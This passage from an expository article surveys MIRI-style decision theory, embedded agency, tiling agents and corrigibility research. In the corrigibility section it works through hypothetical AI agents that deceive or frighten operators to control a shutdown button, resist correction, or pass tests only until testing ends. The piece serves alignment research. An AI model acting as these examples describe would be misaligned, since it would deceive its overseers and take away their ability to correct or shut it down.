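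An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a similar problem. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, calculating the average outcome "given that I take the $10" requires dividing zero by zero. Adding a little doubt, since no machine can be sure that its hardware will work, avoids the division by zero but can still lead the agent to choose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an EDT agent choosing between $1 and $100, where a cosmic ray will very rarely flip its choice and leave it with a $1,000 medical bill. If the agent nearly always takes the $1, it takes the $100 only when a ray has hit it. It therefore correctly expects to lose $900 if it takes the $100, so it keeps taking the $1.

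Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns what happens. Demski and Garrabrant agree that this often works, but point out that doing something unpredictably can have a different result from doing it as a habit. They imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer would reject an agent with a policy of stealing, but might not predict a single random theft, which could then go unpunished.

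### The philosophers' objections

In *A critique of functional decision theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill attacked FDT with a case he called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right one. She made only one mistake in every trillion trillion predictions. You can see the bomb, and you will never meet another person or face another prediction. Under FDT, you should still take the left box, because if your decision function returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks that under any acceptable theory, people who know exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

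Demski replied in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that one should judge a policy by the odds before anyone looks in the boxes. People who would take the left box save $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. He argued that objecting to the policy because of the one person who burns is like complaining about a bet at excellent odds because it happened to lose.

The same idea is more appealing in a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. When her card is low, she would like to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses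 25 cents each time. To keep Bob from knowing when her card is high, she has to give up the 25 cents she would save by showing a low one.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who had refereed the paper for the journal that rejected it, made a complaint similar to MacAskill's. Suppose someone is blackmailing you and you can avoid ruin by paying $1. FDT may tell you to refuse because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replied, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Whether FDT recommends refusing depends on the stakes and on how well the blackmailer predicts you. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000, so refusing is the better policy only if the chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects you to pay is below one in a thousand.

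In discussion with a reader, Schwarz granted that, averaged over a population, purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents. He preferred to ask which theory does better in each situation, however the agent got there. He also thought a designer could get the same benefits by changing what a CDT agent cares about. A proud CDT agent would refuse to pay blackmailers, and one that cared about its twin would cooperate with it.

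Another of his cases is harder to answer by appealing to averages. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children and be miserable, as it told his father. Schwarz couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents did better here.

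Yudkowsky and Soares claimed only that FDT seemed to do at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on which theory it follows. They admitted that they couldn't define fairness formally, and MacAskill thought this made the claim weak. Demski agreed that the paper had "dropped the ball" on this point. He made a narrower claim that in ordinary one-player games, updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT that the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, picks the policy with the highest average result as judged before play begins.

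Both critics also objected to the gap that MIRI had acknowledged. MacAskill called FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". He imagined a predictor who just knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and argued that FDT gives no way to tell whether her forecast depends on your decision function or merely correlates with it. Schwarz pointed out that in ordinary mathematics everything follows from a falsehood, so supposing that FDT's output were different would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

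Demski conceded that logical counterfactuals were "a grave difficulty" and said that logical induction had so far yielded only something closer to EDT. His defense was that every theory will face the same difficulty once it has to cover agents that can prove things about their own actions. The five-and-ten problem supports this, since it involves neither a predictor nor FDT. But FDT is still incomplete, which is a more damaging objection than Bomb because it doesn't rest on intuitions about a strange case.

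The argument over intuitions has not moved much. A July 2026 essay, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, described it as an impasse and suggested reading FDT as a theory of which commitments to make. On that reading, FDT is better suited to designing an agent than to advising a person already facing the bomb. Wei Dai had suggested something similar in a comment on MacAskill's critique. He thought a person who cares about their own survival and not a simulated copy's might reasonably take the right box, but he saw no reason to build an AI that is selfish in that way.

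### Why MIRI cared, and what it thought it had achieved

Yudkowsky and Soares argued that the work had practical value because programs are easier to copy and predict than people. AI systems should therefore often face situations like Newcomb's problem, both with each other and with programmers trying to predict them. Cooperation, credible promises and resistance to threats all depend on how an agent responds to being predicted. They also noted that a CDT agent, given the chance, would rewrite itself to stop using CDT in future dilemmas, so anyone who built a self-modifying machine on CDT could not count on it to keep reasoning that way.

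Demski and Garrabrant studied the five-and-ten problem for a different reason. It showed that nobody could say what it means for an agent inside the world to choose, even when the world is very simple and the agent knows everything about it. They weren't worried that a future machine would get stuck choosing between $5 and $10. People take the $10 without any trouble, so human decision-making must involve something that the formal theories leave out, which made the problem a good target for deconfusion.

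In 2018, Nate Soares counted the line of theories leading to FDT among MIRI's conceptual advances, and listed cooperation between programs as a smaller result. In MIRI's 2019 fundraiser post, Demski reported "a big update" against treating learning and decision-making as separate problems, and said he was moving towards theories of learning. This shift is easy to understand. Under updateless decision theory, an agent should do what its earlier self would have chosen, but a real agent's earlier self can't have thought of everything. Demski still worked on decision theory, and in MIRI's December 2020 update he listed a new argument that a CDT agent can be led into bets that lose it money, calling it a "large-ish decision theory result". The problem of logical counterfactuals was still open.

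## Embedded agency: agents that reason about themselves

The agent can't work out what would happen if it took the other banknote because the agent is part of the world it is thinking about. From 2018, MIRI's researchers treated this difficulty as part of a larger problem, embedded agency, which Demski and Garrabrant explained with two characters.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He is smart enough to picture the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

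Emmy lives inside her environment. She has no controller for acting on it from outside, and her choice is just another fact about the world. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold an accurate model of it. She can change herself, for better or worse, and her parts may work against each other.

Theorists understand Alexei well. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal version of him called AIXI. Like Solomonoff's ideal reasoner, AIXI predicts by weighing every program that could be producing what it observes. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI discards the programs that its observations contradict and takes the action with the highest expected total reward according to the programs that remain. But AIXI considers only environments that a computer could run, and no computer can run AIXI,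 so it never considers a world that contains itself. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy as well as they understood AIXI.

"Embedded Agency" divides the problems facing Emmy, its example of an embedded agent, into four overlapping groups. They are decision theory (how she can choose), embedded world-models (how she can think about a world bigger than she is), subsystem alignment (how she can keep her parts from working against her) and robust delegation (how she can trust a more capable successor, including her own future self).

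### A world too big to model

The standard way to learn from evidence is to start with a list of possible worlds and use Bayes' theorem to shift belief towards those that predict well. The strongest guarantees for this method assume that the true world is on the list. Emmy's list can't include the true world, because a full model of it would include a full model of Emmy, which is too big for her own head to hold.

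Some guarantees still hold. If Emmy gives a hypothesis a starting weight of 1/1,024, her predictions will never fall more than a total of 10 bits behind that hypothesis's. But her beliefs may never settle. If she thinks a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and the coin is actually fair, chance will make her nearly certain of one hypothesis and then of the other, forever.

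The problem is worse when the world reacts to an agent's beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of mapping an unfinished road whose builders will look at the map and build the road differently. Players of rock-paper-scissors who try to predict each other have a similar problem. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a theoretical remedy called a reflective oracle. This imaginary device answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it, and it answers at random wherever a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents with such a device can hold consistent beliefs about one another, but they need unlimited computing power. Demski later compared the device to "prophecy" because it lets a program look ahead to its own output.

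Emmy also has to think in terms of tables and chairs rather than atoms, and to switch between levels of description that don't quite match. Everything people value seems to belong to the higher levels. Nobody has a general account of what an AI's goal should mean if the AI's improved model of physics leaves out something the goal refers to.

### Enemies within

To solve hard problems, an agent often has to search through many possible solutions, and some of these may be optimizers with their own goals. In Soares's comparison of training with evolution, people are such optimizers. An optimizer that understands it is being tested might behave well only until the test ends.

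Demski and Garrabrant used a simple case to show how little testing can guarantee. You want a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. You can't understand the code, so you run the program and watch. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before printing a 0. As programs get longer, the longest possible wait grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, and so does the average wait over all programs of the same length. Someone who can read the code might settle the question at once, which is why MIRI wanted systems that people could understand.

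### Asking for slightly the wrong thing

Delegation is hard partly because the first agent usually can't say exactly what it wants and can give only a proxy. Optimizing hard for a proxy tends to break its link to the goal, which economists know as Goodhart's law. If you pick basketball players by height alone, they will on average be worse than their height suggests. A proxy may also be correlated with the goal without causing it, just as carrying an umbrella won't make it rain. A proxy that works for ordinary options may fail completely for extreme ones, and an intelligent opponent may manipulate it.

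One partial remedy is Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of a range of actions that people trust on average, rather than taking the option that looks best. If its estimates for the whole range are off by at most *c* on average, it will overestimate its choice by at most *c*/0.01, or 100*c*, on average. Someone still has to supply the trusted range and an acceptable level of risk. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers, so they might not share its caution.

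### Why a proof-based agent can't trust its copy

That question of what lasts is called the tiling problem. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They studied agents that reason by formal proof, because logicians already had good tools for systems that refer to themselves.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if a proof system *T*, such as the Peano axioms, proves that the action is safe. The agent wants to build a child that follows the same rule with the same *T*. Building the child is also an action, so the agent first needs a proof in *T* that whatever the child does will be safe.

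It could predict everything the child will do and check each action, but then it would gain nothing from a more intelligent child. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to driving in a new city. You plan the route in advance, but not every step you will take, and trust your future self with the rest. The agent therefore has to reason from the child's rule. With □*P* for "*T* proves *P*", it knows that

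child does *b* → □(*b* is safe)

and it needs

child does *b* → *b* is safe.

The missing link is □(*b* is safe) → *b* is safe. This looks harmless, since it only expresses confidence in a system that the agent already uses. But by Löb's theorem, the 1955 result that lets two FairBots cooperate, *T* can prove □*P* → *P* only if it can prove *P* itself. In symbols:

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.

If *T* supplied the missing link for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including releasing a plague. If *T* also proved that releasing a plague is unsafe, it would contradict itself. An agent whose proofs are reliable can't have this general trust in them, so it can't approve a child that reasons exactly as it does, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

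Löb's proof uses a sentence *L* that means "if *L* is provable, then *P*". Suppose *T* proves □*P* → *P*. It can then reason as follows:

1. If *L* is provable, then "□*L* → *P*" is provable, because that is what *L* means. It is also provable that *L* is provable, since *T* can check proofs. Together these give a proof of *P*, so □*L* → □*P*.
2. Since □*P* → *P*, it follows that □*L* → *P*.
3. But that is what *L* means, so *T* has now proved *L*.
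4. *T* can confirm that it has proved *L*, which gives □*L*. By step 2, *P* follows.

The argument needs only a few basic rules about provability and a way to write self-referential sentences, so the obstacle isn't limited to arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives contradictions in several standard logics of knowledge and belief when an agent can form such sentences. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy are based on one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the obstacle and are meant for agents with roughly human-like knowledge and belief.

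### Three generations of weaker systems

Löb's theorem doesn't stop a system from vouching for a weaker one. Let *C* be the Peano axioms. Let *B* be *C* with the added assumption that whatever *C* proves is true, and let *A* be *B* with the added assumption that whatever *B* proves is true. Now give each generation a different system:

1. The first agent reasons in *A*. Its child will act only when *B* proves an action safe, and *A* assumes that *B*'s theorems are true. Whatever the child does will therefore be safe, including building a child of its own, so the first agent approves it.
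2. The second agent reasons in *B* and wants a child that reasons in *C*. *B* assumes that *C*'s theorems are true, so the second agent approves as well.
3. The third agent reasons in *C*, which has no such assumption about itself. It can't approve a child that also uses *C*, so it must either settle for something weaker still or stop.

The reasoning is sound because no agent here trusts its own proof system. But each generation can prove less than its parent. For example, *B* can prove that the Peano axioms are consistent, but *C* can't. To allow a hundred generations before reaching the Peano axioms, the designers would have to build in a hundred assumptions at the start. An AI that rewrote itself to become more capable would have to adopt a weaker proof system each time.

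Other workarounds give up something else. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by the mathematician Nik Weaver, suggests making the second agent an assistant that can prove theorems but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The paper also describes two constructions from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft that produce an endless sequence of agents. Each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

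An endless line of agents faces a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Imagine an agent that must press a button at some point. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or make sure that a later one does, so it doesn't press it today. Every later version reasons the same way, so none presses the button and each one's trust in the next is unfounded. Demski and Garrabrant saw the task as avoiding both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle, with little room between them. In 2019 the known results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

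### The solution that Soares announced

In MIRI's 2018 update, Nate Soares wrote that he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version" of the tiling problem. He was working mainly on MIRI's newer, undisclosed research at the time, and he gave the result as an example of how the strands of that research helped each other. In a footnote, he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and added that he wasn't putting much time into writing papers.

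The paper doesn't seem to have appeared. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reviews earlier work on tiling. It cites the 2013 draft for the logical approach, says that this approach faced serious obstacles because of Löb's theorem, and cites no tiling paper by Soares. Soares may well have had a correct solution. But without a published statement of what he assumed and proved, nobody outside MIRI can tell whether he had removed the obstacle or found another workaround with its own drawbacks. Other researchers couldn't build on his work either, which matters because the project's stated purpose was to pass clearer concepts to the people who would need them.

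### Demski's work on trust

Demski kept working on tiling after he left MIRI. In November 2024 he advertised for volunteers in *Seeking Collaborators*, saying that he knew of nobody else still working on the problem. He thought short timelines were part of the reason, since the results were still very theoretical. He nevertheless considered tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach in theoretical AI safety, because it directly addresses when people can justifiably trust an AI.

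He had also changed the problem. In the discussion below the announcement, he appears to have written that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach, and that maximizing expected value was a better way of looking at agents than searching for safety proofs. An agent that weighs probabilities doesn't need a proof that every action is safe, and Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

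*Understanding Trust* gives the first tiling theorems for agents that follow updateless decision theory, the policy-based relative of FDT. One agent trusts another, which may be its own later self, if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when it had the chance. For the most interesting theorem, Demski and his co-authors compare a self-modifying action *m* with the ordinary actions *a* available at the same moment. They show that

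*E*(*V* | I do *m*) ≤ the largest *E*(*V* | I do *a*),

where *V* is again the value of the outcome and *E* is its average. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

The argument starts with a robot that could use a soldering iron to force itself to do *X* tomorrow. It could also pretend to solder and then do *X* anyway. If the world responds only to what the robot does, not to how it thinks, both plans are equally good. The robot doesn't have to know what it will do tomorrow. It knows that it will use the same decision procedure as today, and it expects that procedure to find an option at least as good as *X*, so it loses nothing by leaving its circuits alone.

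The theorem assumes that each modification changes only one of the agent's responses and can't set off further modifications. It also assumes that the agent coordinates with itself. Suppose you ask the agent twice to press a red or a green button, telling it which turn it is on but wiping its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it makes each choice separately and expects to press red on the other turn, it will press red both times, and it would have a reason to rewrite itself.

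Demski and colleagues worried most about the assumption that the agent must know how good its future choice will be, or at least not underestimate it, without knowing what the choice is. They compared this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move. A machine with limited time to think would rarely know that. Logical induction handles limited thinking, but its early prices are unreliable, which is a problem for updateless decision theory because it defers to the agent's earlier self. Demski and colleagues suggested extra conditions that might fix this, but they expected the results to still be "woefully unrealistic".

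A later paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to relax the assumption about future choices. If the agent underestimates the value of its future choice by at most some amount, rewriting itself can't appear to gain more than that amount. With repeated decisions and suitable learning, the average error shrinks towards zero. This is closer to how a real agent might come to trust itself, but a small average error over a very long time still allows serious mistakes on particular days. The result also requires either extra assumptions about how the agent's decisions fit together or an agent that must keep exploring, which has the drawback shown in the example of the would-be security guard.

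In January 2026, Demski described his next step in *Understanding Trust Project Update*. The 2025 theorems had treated self-modification as a separate class of actions that always work as planned. His follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, allowed any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to Emmy's position, since a fall down the stairs can change how she thinks, just as brain surgery can. Demski called the paper an incremental improvement. By then, most of his hope came from condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which might allow definitions of agency and alignment that still apply when the agent changes how it describes the world.

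### Cartesian frames, finite factored sets and infra-Bayesianism

Other work inspired by embedded agency went back to the boundary between agent and world. In 2020 Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames, which are tables with a row for each thing an agent might do, a column for each thing its environment might do, and the resulting world in each cell. Ordinary decision theory starts with one such table, whereas Garrabrant started with the set of possible worlds and treated each table as one way of dividing them into an agent and its environment. One table might treat a football team as the agent, and another a single player, with the rest of the team as part of the environment. He then worked out how the tables relate to each other.

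The frames also define control and observation precisely. An agent controls a fact if one of its rows guarantees that the fact is true, and another guarantees that it is false, whatever the environment does. It observes a fact if, for any two of its rows, it also has a row that matches the first when the fact holds and the second when it doesn't. As long as there is some environment, no agent can both control and observe the same fact. If it could, it could make the fact false when it is true and true when it is false, which is impossible. However, Cartesian frames describe only what is possible, and don't include probabilities or limits on computation.

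Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets in 2021 to study how an agent might discover which facts come before others. Judea Pearl's methods for finding causes start with a given list of variables. Garrabrant instead started with a finite set of outcomes and looked at every way of breaking it down into independent factors, as the squares of a chessboard can be broken down into rows and columns. One fact comes before another if the factors that determine the first are among those that determine the second.

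Suppose someone sends a 1 with 80% probability and otherwise a 0, and noise flips the message 10% of the time. The sent and received messages are correlated, but the correlation alone doesn't show which came first. Whether they differ is also a variable. The chance that they differ is 10% whichever message was sent, but about 3% if a 1 arrives and 31% if a 0 arrives. Unless this pattern is a coincidence, the sent message came first. This is an advance for Emmy, who has to find useful variables for herself, but the theory assumes a finite set of outcomes and doesn't provide an efficient way to search it.

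Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism, from 2020, deals with the missing true world. A hypothesis no longer has to describe everything. It might state only that it rains on even-numbered days and leave the other days open. Mathematically, such a hypothesis is a set *H* of probability distributions, including every distribution that fits the claim. The agent chooses the action *a* that maximizes

the smallest *E*ₚ(*V* | *a*) for any *p* in *H*,

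so it prepares for the worst case that the hypothesis allows. Emmy could then learn and use a true fact about the rain without modelling the rest of the universe.

The framework can also represent a perfect predictor, as in Newcomb's problem, by assigning the agent an infinite reward whenever the prediction is wrong. An agent that always expects the worst then ignores that possibility. Demski thought that infra-Bayesianism might help make cautious strategies like quantilization tile. But its pessimism won't suit every decision, and calculating with large sets of distributions is generally harder than calculating with one.

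### From formalism to a machine

The purpose of this work, like that of logical induction, is deconfusion, not the design of an AI. But Demski and Garrabrant admitted that the features that make a model impossible to run can also make it too unlike what it models. AIXI's unlimited size, for example, removes the problems that Emmy has to solve.

"Embedded Agency" also does not argue that AI developers need these ideas. It presents embedded agency as a puzzle to pursue out of curiosity, more like science than engineering. It notes that evolution produced human brains by brute force without understanding any of this, which shows that an intelligent agent can be built without the theory. But it says that the theory probably won't arrive as a by-product of building more capable systems, and that developers with confused concepts of agency would be in a bad position.

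Another gap between the theorems and neural networks is that the agent in *Understanding Trust* has a known decision rule and a known measure of value, while a trained network comes with neither written down. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators* suggested an easier target, an AI whose learning method stays fixed while the rest of it becomes very capable, which might remove the need for a theory of unlimited self-improvement. The reply was that if nobody knows what algorithm a system has learned, nobody can rule out agents inside it with their own views about self-improvement. The problem of trusting a successor would then also arise for the system's own parts.

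Demski wrote in 2024 that tiling results had "a long way to go" before they could offer concrete and non-obvious advice. His mentor page at MATS, a research training programme, describes a project on when one logical inductor, representing human scientific and philosophical progress, should trust another, representing the progress of AI. He hopes that such work will eventually produce advice for engineers who build language models. Meanwhile, according to MATS, he is trying to guess what that advice would be, so that people can test some of it on existing systems.

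## Corrigibility: an AI that lets itself be switched off

An agent that tiles passes its goals on unchanged to every later version of itself. If its makers gave it the wrong goals, it will protect those too. MIRI therefore also wanted AIs to be corrigible, meaning that they would accept correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating their operators. The 2014 agenda placed corrigibility under error tolerance, the topic on which MIRI later rated its own progress lowest.

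An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown even if it doesn't value its own survival. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that cares only about how many titanium cubes there are. If its operators switch it off or change its goal, there will be fewer cubes, so it has a reason to stop them, and to hide its intentions until it can. It would have the same reason even if it knew they had meant to give it a different goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) made this argument about nearly any agent that maximizes the expected value of a fixed goal.

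Soares and colleagues rejected the simple remedy of penalizing the agent for deceiving people or blocking the off-switch. An agent with the wrong goal would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would look for methods that their definition of deception had missed. They compared the penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted an agent that had no incentive to deceive people or block the off-switch.

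Programmers could also leave the agent unsure of its goal and let it learn from people. Suppose they tell it to maximize everyone's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by showing that they are dissatisfied. The agent would be unsure what satisfies people but would not doubt that satisfaction was the right goal. It might therefore investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

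### Five conditions

Soares and colleagues reduced the question to a small model, the shutdown problem. An agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written a normal goal *U*ₙ, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown goal *U*ₛ. They want to combine these into one goal *U* that meets five conditions:

1. The agent has reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
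2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has reason to build successors and assistants only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes *U*ₙ.

A simple program can meet all of these, because it can't think of disabling its shutdown code or talking people out of using it. Condition 3 matters because an agent that wants to be off and can't reach the button might do something terrible to make people press it.

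The obvious approach is to give shutdown a fixed value. Say normal operation is worth 100 points to the agent and shutdown is worth 20, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. By deceiving them, at a cost of 1 point, the agent can cut that chance to 10%:

- Honesty: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60
- Deception: 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 20 = 91.1

So it deceives them. Now make shutdown worth 200 points, and let the agent spend 1 point on frightening the programmers, which raises the chance of a press to 90%:

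- Staying calm: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150
- Frightening them: 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 200 = 189.9

Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 100 would work only until the value of normal operation changed. If a setback cut that value to 60, the agent would want someone to press the button, and if a stroke of luck raised it above 100, the agent would want to prevent anyone from pressing it.

### Making the agent indifferent

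Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had started from a similar difficulty. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would simply take control of the guard or the explosives, unless it was somehow indifferent to the explosion. Stuart Armstrong was also a co-author of the 2015 paper, which used a version of his idea that recalculates the value of shutdown for each action *a*:

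*U* = *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button

*U* = *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*) if someone does

*f*(*a*) = *E*(*U*ₙ | no press, *a*) − *E*(*U*ₛ | press, *a*)

The correction *f* gives the agent whatever it expects to lose by shutting down, and takes away whatever it expects to gain. If shutdown is again worth 20 points and normal operation is worth 100, an honest agent gets a correction of 100 − 20 = 80, which makes shutdown worth 100 too. If the agent deceives its programmers, normal operation is worth 99, so the correction falls to 79 and shutdown is also worth 99. Honesty is therefore better by 1 point, however likely the button is to be pressed. The agent won't give up even a fraction of a point to change that likelihood.

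This also meets condition 1. The correction depends only on the agent's earlier action, so once someone has pressed the button, the agent can't change it and acts to maximize *U*ₛ. Before the button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues *U*ₙ and is certain that nobody will ever press it.

### What indifference leaves broken

An agent that is certain nobody will press the button sees no point in keeping it working. Soares and colleagues imagined an AI in charge of a construction project, writing the software for its heavy machinery. Suppose that software which ignores the shutdown button is very slightly easier to write, but would make a shutdown disastrous:

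| Software | Normal operation | Shutdown before correction | Correction | Shutdown after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 100 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Ignores the button | 100.01 | −1,000 | 1,100.01 | 100.01 |

The agent writes software that ignores the button because this gains it a hundredth of a point, and the correction makes up for the shutdown, however bad it would be. The agent would take no more care over its own shutdown code whenever it rewrote itself, so condition 4 fails completely.

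Soares and colleagues thought this would be hard to repair because conditions 4 and 5 conflict. A pure maximizer of *U*ₙ wouldn't devote any resources to a button, so an agent that does must depart from *U*ₙ, and nobody could say by how much. If the programmers told it to preserve the button at all costs, it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that the button worked.

The other fault is that the correction can give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. But it could also build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so normal operation "given no press" is worth 10 points. The correction makes shutdown worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the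 arm because it then expects 10 points however the coin lands.

The arm is harmless, but an agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever it got bad news, so that people would press the button. If its programmers tended to press the button after events that the agent considered good news, it would have a reason to change the programmers. So conditions 2 and 3 fail as well, although the agent would never sacrifice anything just to change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues thought this resembled evidential decision theory, which also treats actions as news, and that a different way of supposing that the button isn't pressed might fix this part of the problem.

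Even with a perfect way to combine the goals, researchers would still need to define shutdown. An AI halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it let go of the machinery at once, but making everything safe first would keep it active for hours or days. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide open" and that solving it might mean giving up utility maximization.

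### The claim that corrigibility is "anti-natural"

MIRI used the shutdown problem to interest outside researchers because it was easy to state. It held workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but according to *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* "nobody came up with a really good idea". In an online discussion in September 2021, Yudkowsky praised Armstrong's work on formalizing the problem and said that, as far as he knew, the problem was "still resisting all attempts at solution".

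In the same discussion he called corrigibility "anti-natural". He thinks the abilities that make a planner capable also work against corrigibility, which is a stronger claim than saying nobody has found the right formula. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints parts of the book's supplement, explains that solving hard problems means finding ways round obstacles, and that a programmer's safeguards are obstacles too. Developers could train the AI to make an exception for its programmers, but the exception would be fragile because it goes against the rest of the AI's thinking.

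Yudkowsky compared training an AI not to manipulate people to training a young AI to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts. A much more intelligent version would probably work out that the answer is 4, because that follows from everything else it knows about arithmetic. He expected the training against manipulation to fail in the same way, in situations too dangerous for anyone to retrain the AI afterwards. He didn't think corrigibility was especially complicated, and guessed its core was simpler than human values as a whole. But he doubted that an AI could learn it from examples labelled by people.

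The comparison with arithmetic assumes part of what it is meant to show. Better reasoning exposes 2 + 2 = 5 as a mistake because it is false, but a goal that includes deferring to people is not false. Better reasoning will undermine that goal only if it conflicts with the AI's other goals or can't be made consistent. The 2015 theorems show such a conflict for particular formulas. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasizes that these results follow straightforwardly from maximizing expected utility. They are therefore hard to avoid for an agent that maximizes a single number, but they don't apply directly to other kinds of agent. The book's supplement concedes that people have put far less effort into this problem than into string theory.

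One response, proposed in *Simplifying Corrigibility*, is to cut the concept to a minimum and solve that first. The argument in the discussion below it is that once an AI is indifferent to having its goals changed, a preference against manipulating people is no longer anti-natural. But the 2015 paper had already shown how hard it is to make an agent indifferent without side effects.

### Agents that don't compare long lives with short ones

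The philosopher Elliott Thornley kept the demands that an agent should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause a press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently, but he dropped the condition about successors. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) sets out the theorem that Thornley proved in 2024. It concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, and it cares about what follows from tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

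This theorem suggests building an agent that has no preference either way, but exact indifference would not work. Imagine an agent that collects coins and is indifferent between a short life with 6 coins, a long life with 10 and a long life with 11. To be consistent, it must also be indifferent between 10 coins and 11, so it has no reason to collect the extra coin. Thornley's solution was incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposed training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent prefers 11 coins to 10 in a long life, and 6 to 5 in a short one, but doesn't rank any long life against any short one.

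Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely it is to run for any given length of time when it compares its actions. It therefore won't give anything up to raise its chance of running longer, which removes the usual reason for resisting shutdown.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that ignoring those probabilities may distort the agent's plans, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons, "If I'm going to jail, I'll wish I had kept the money, and if I'm not, I'll be glad I kept it." The dodger ignores that paying makes jail less likely. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent has two moves to collect coins but gets three more if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses it, while Thornley's agent does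 so only some of the time, however many coins it could have collected in the extra moves. Some of that loss in coins is intended, since an agent that always pressed the button would be resisting shutdown. The loss is a drawback when the operators would be happy for the agent to run longer.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried to train this pattern with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing lives of the same length. They wanted agents to pick a length at random and then collect as many coins as possible in the time available. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended this to new settings and to language models. They measured neutrality by

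−Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length),

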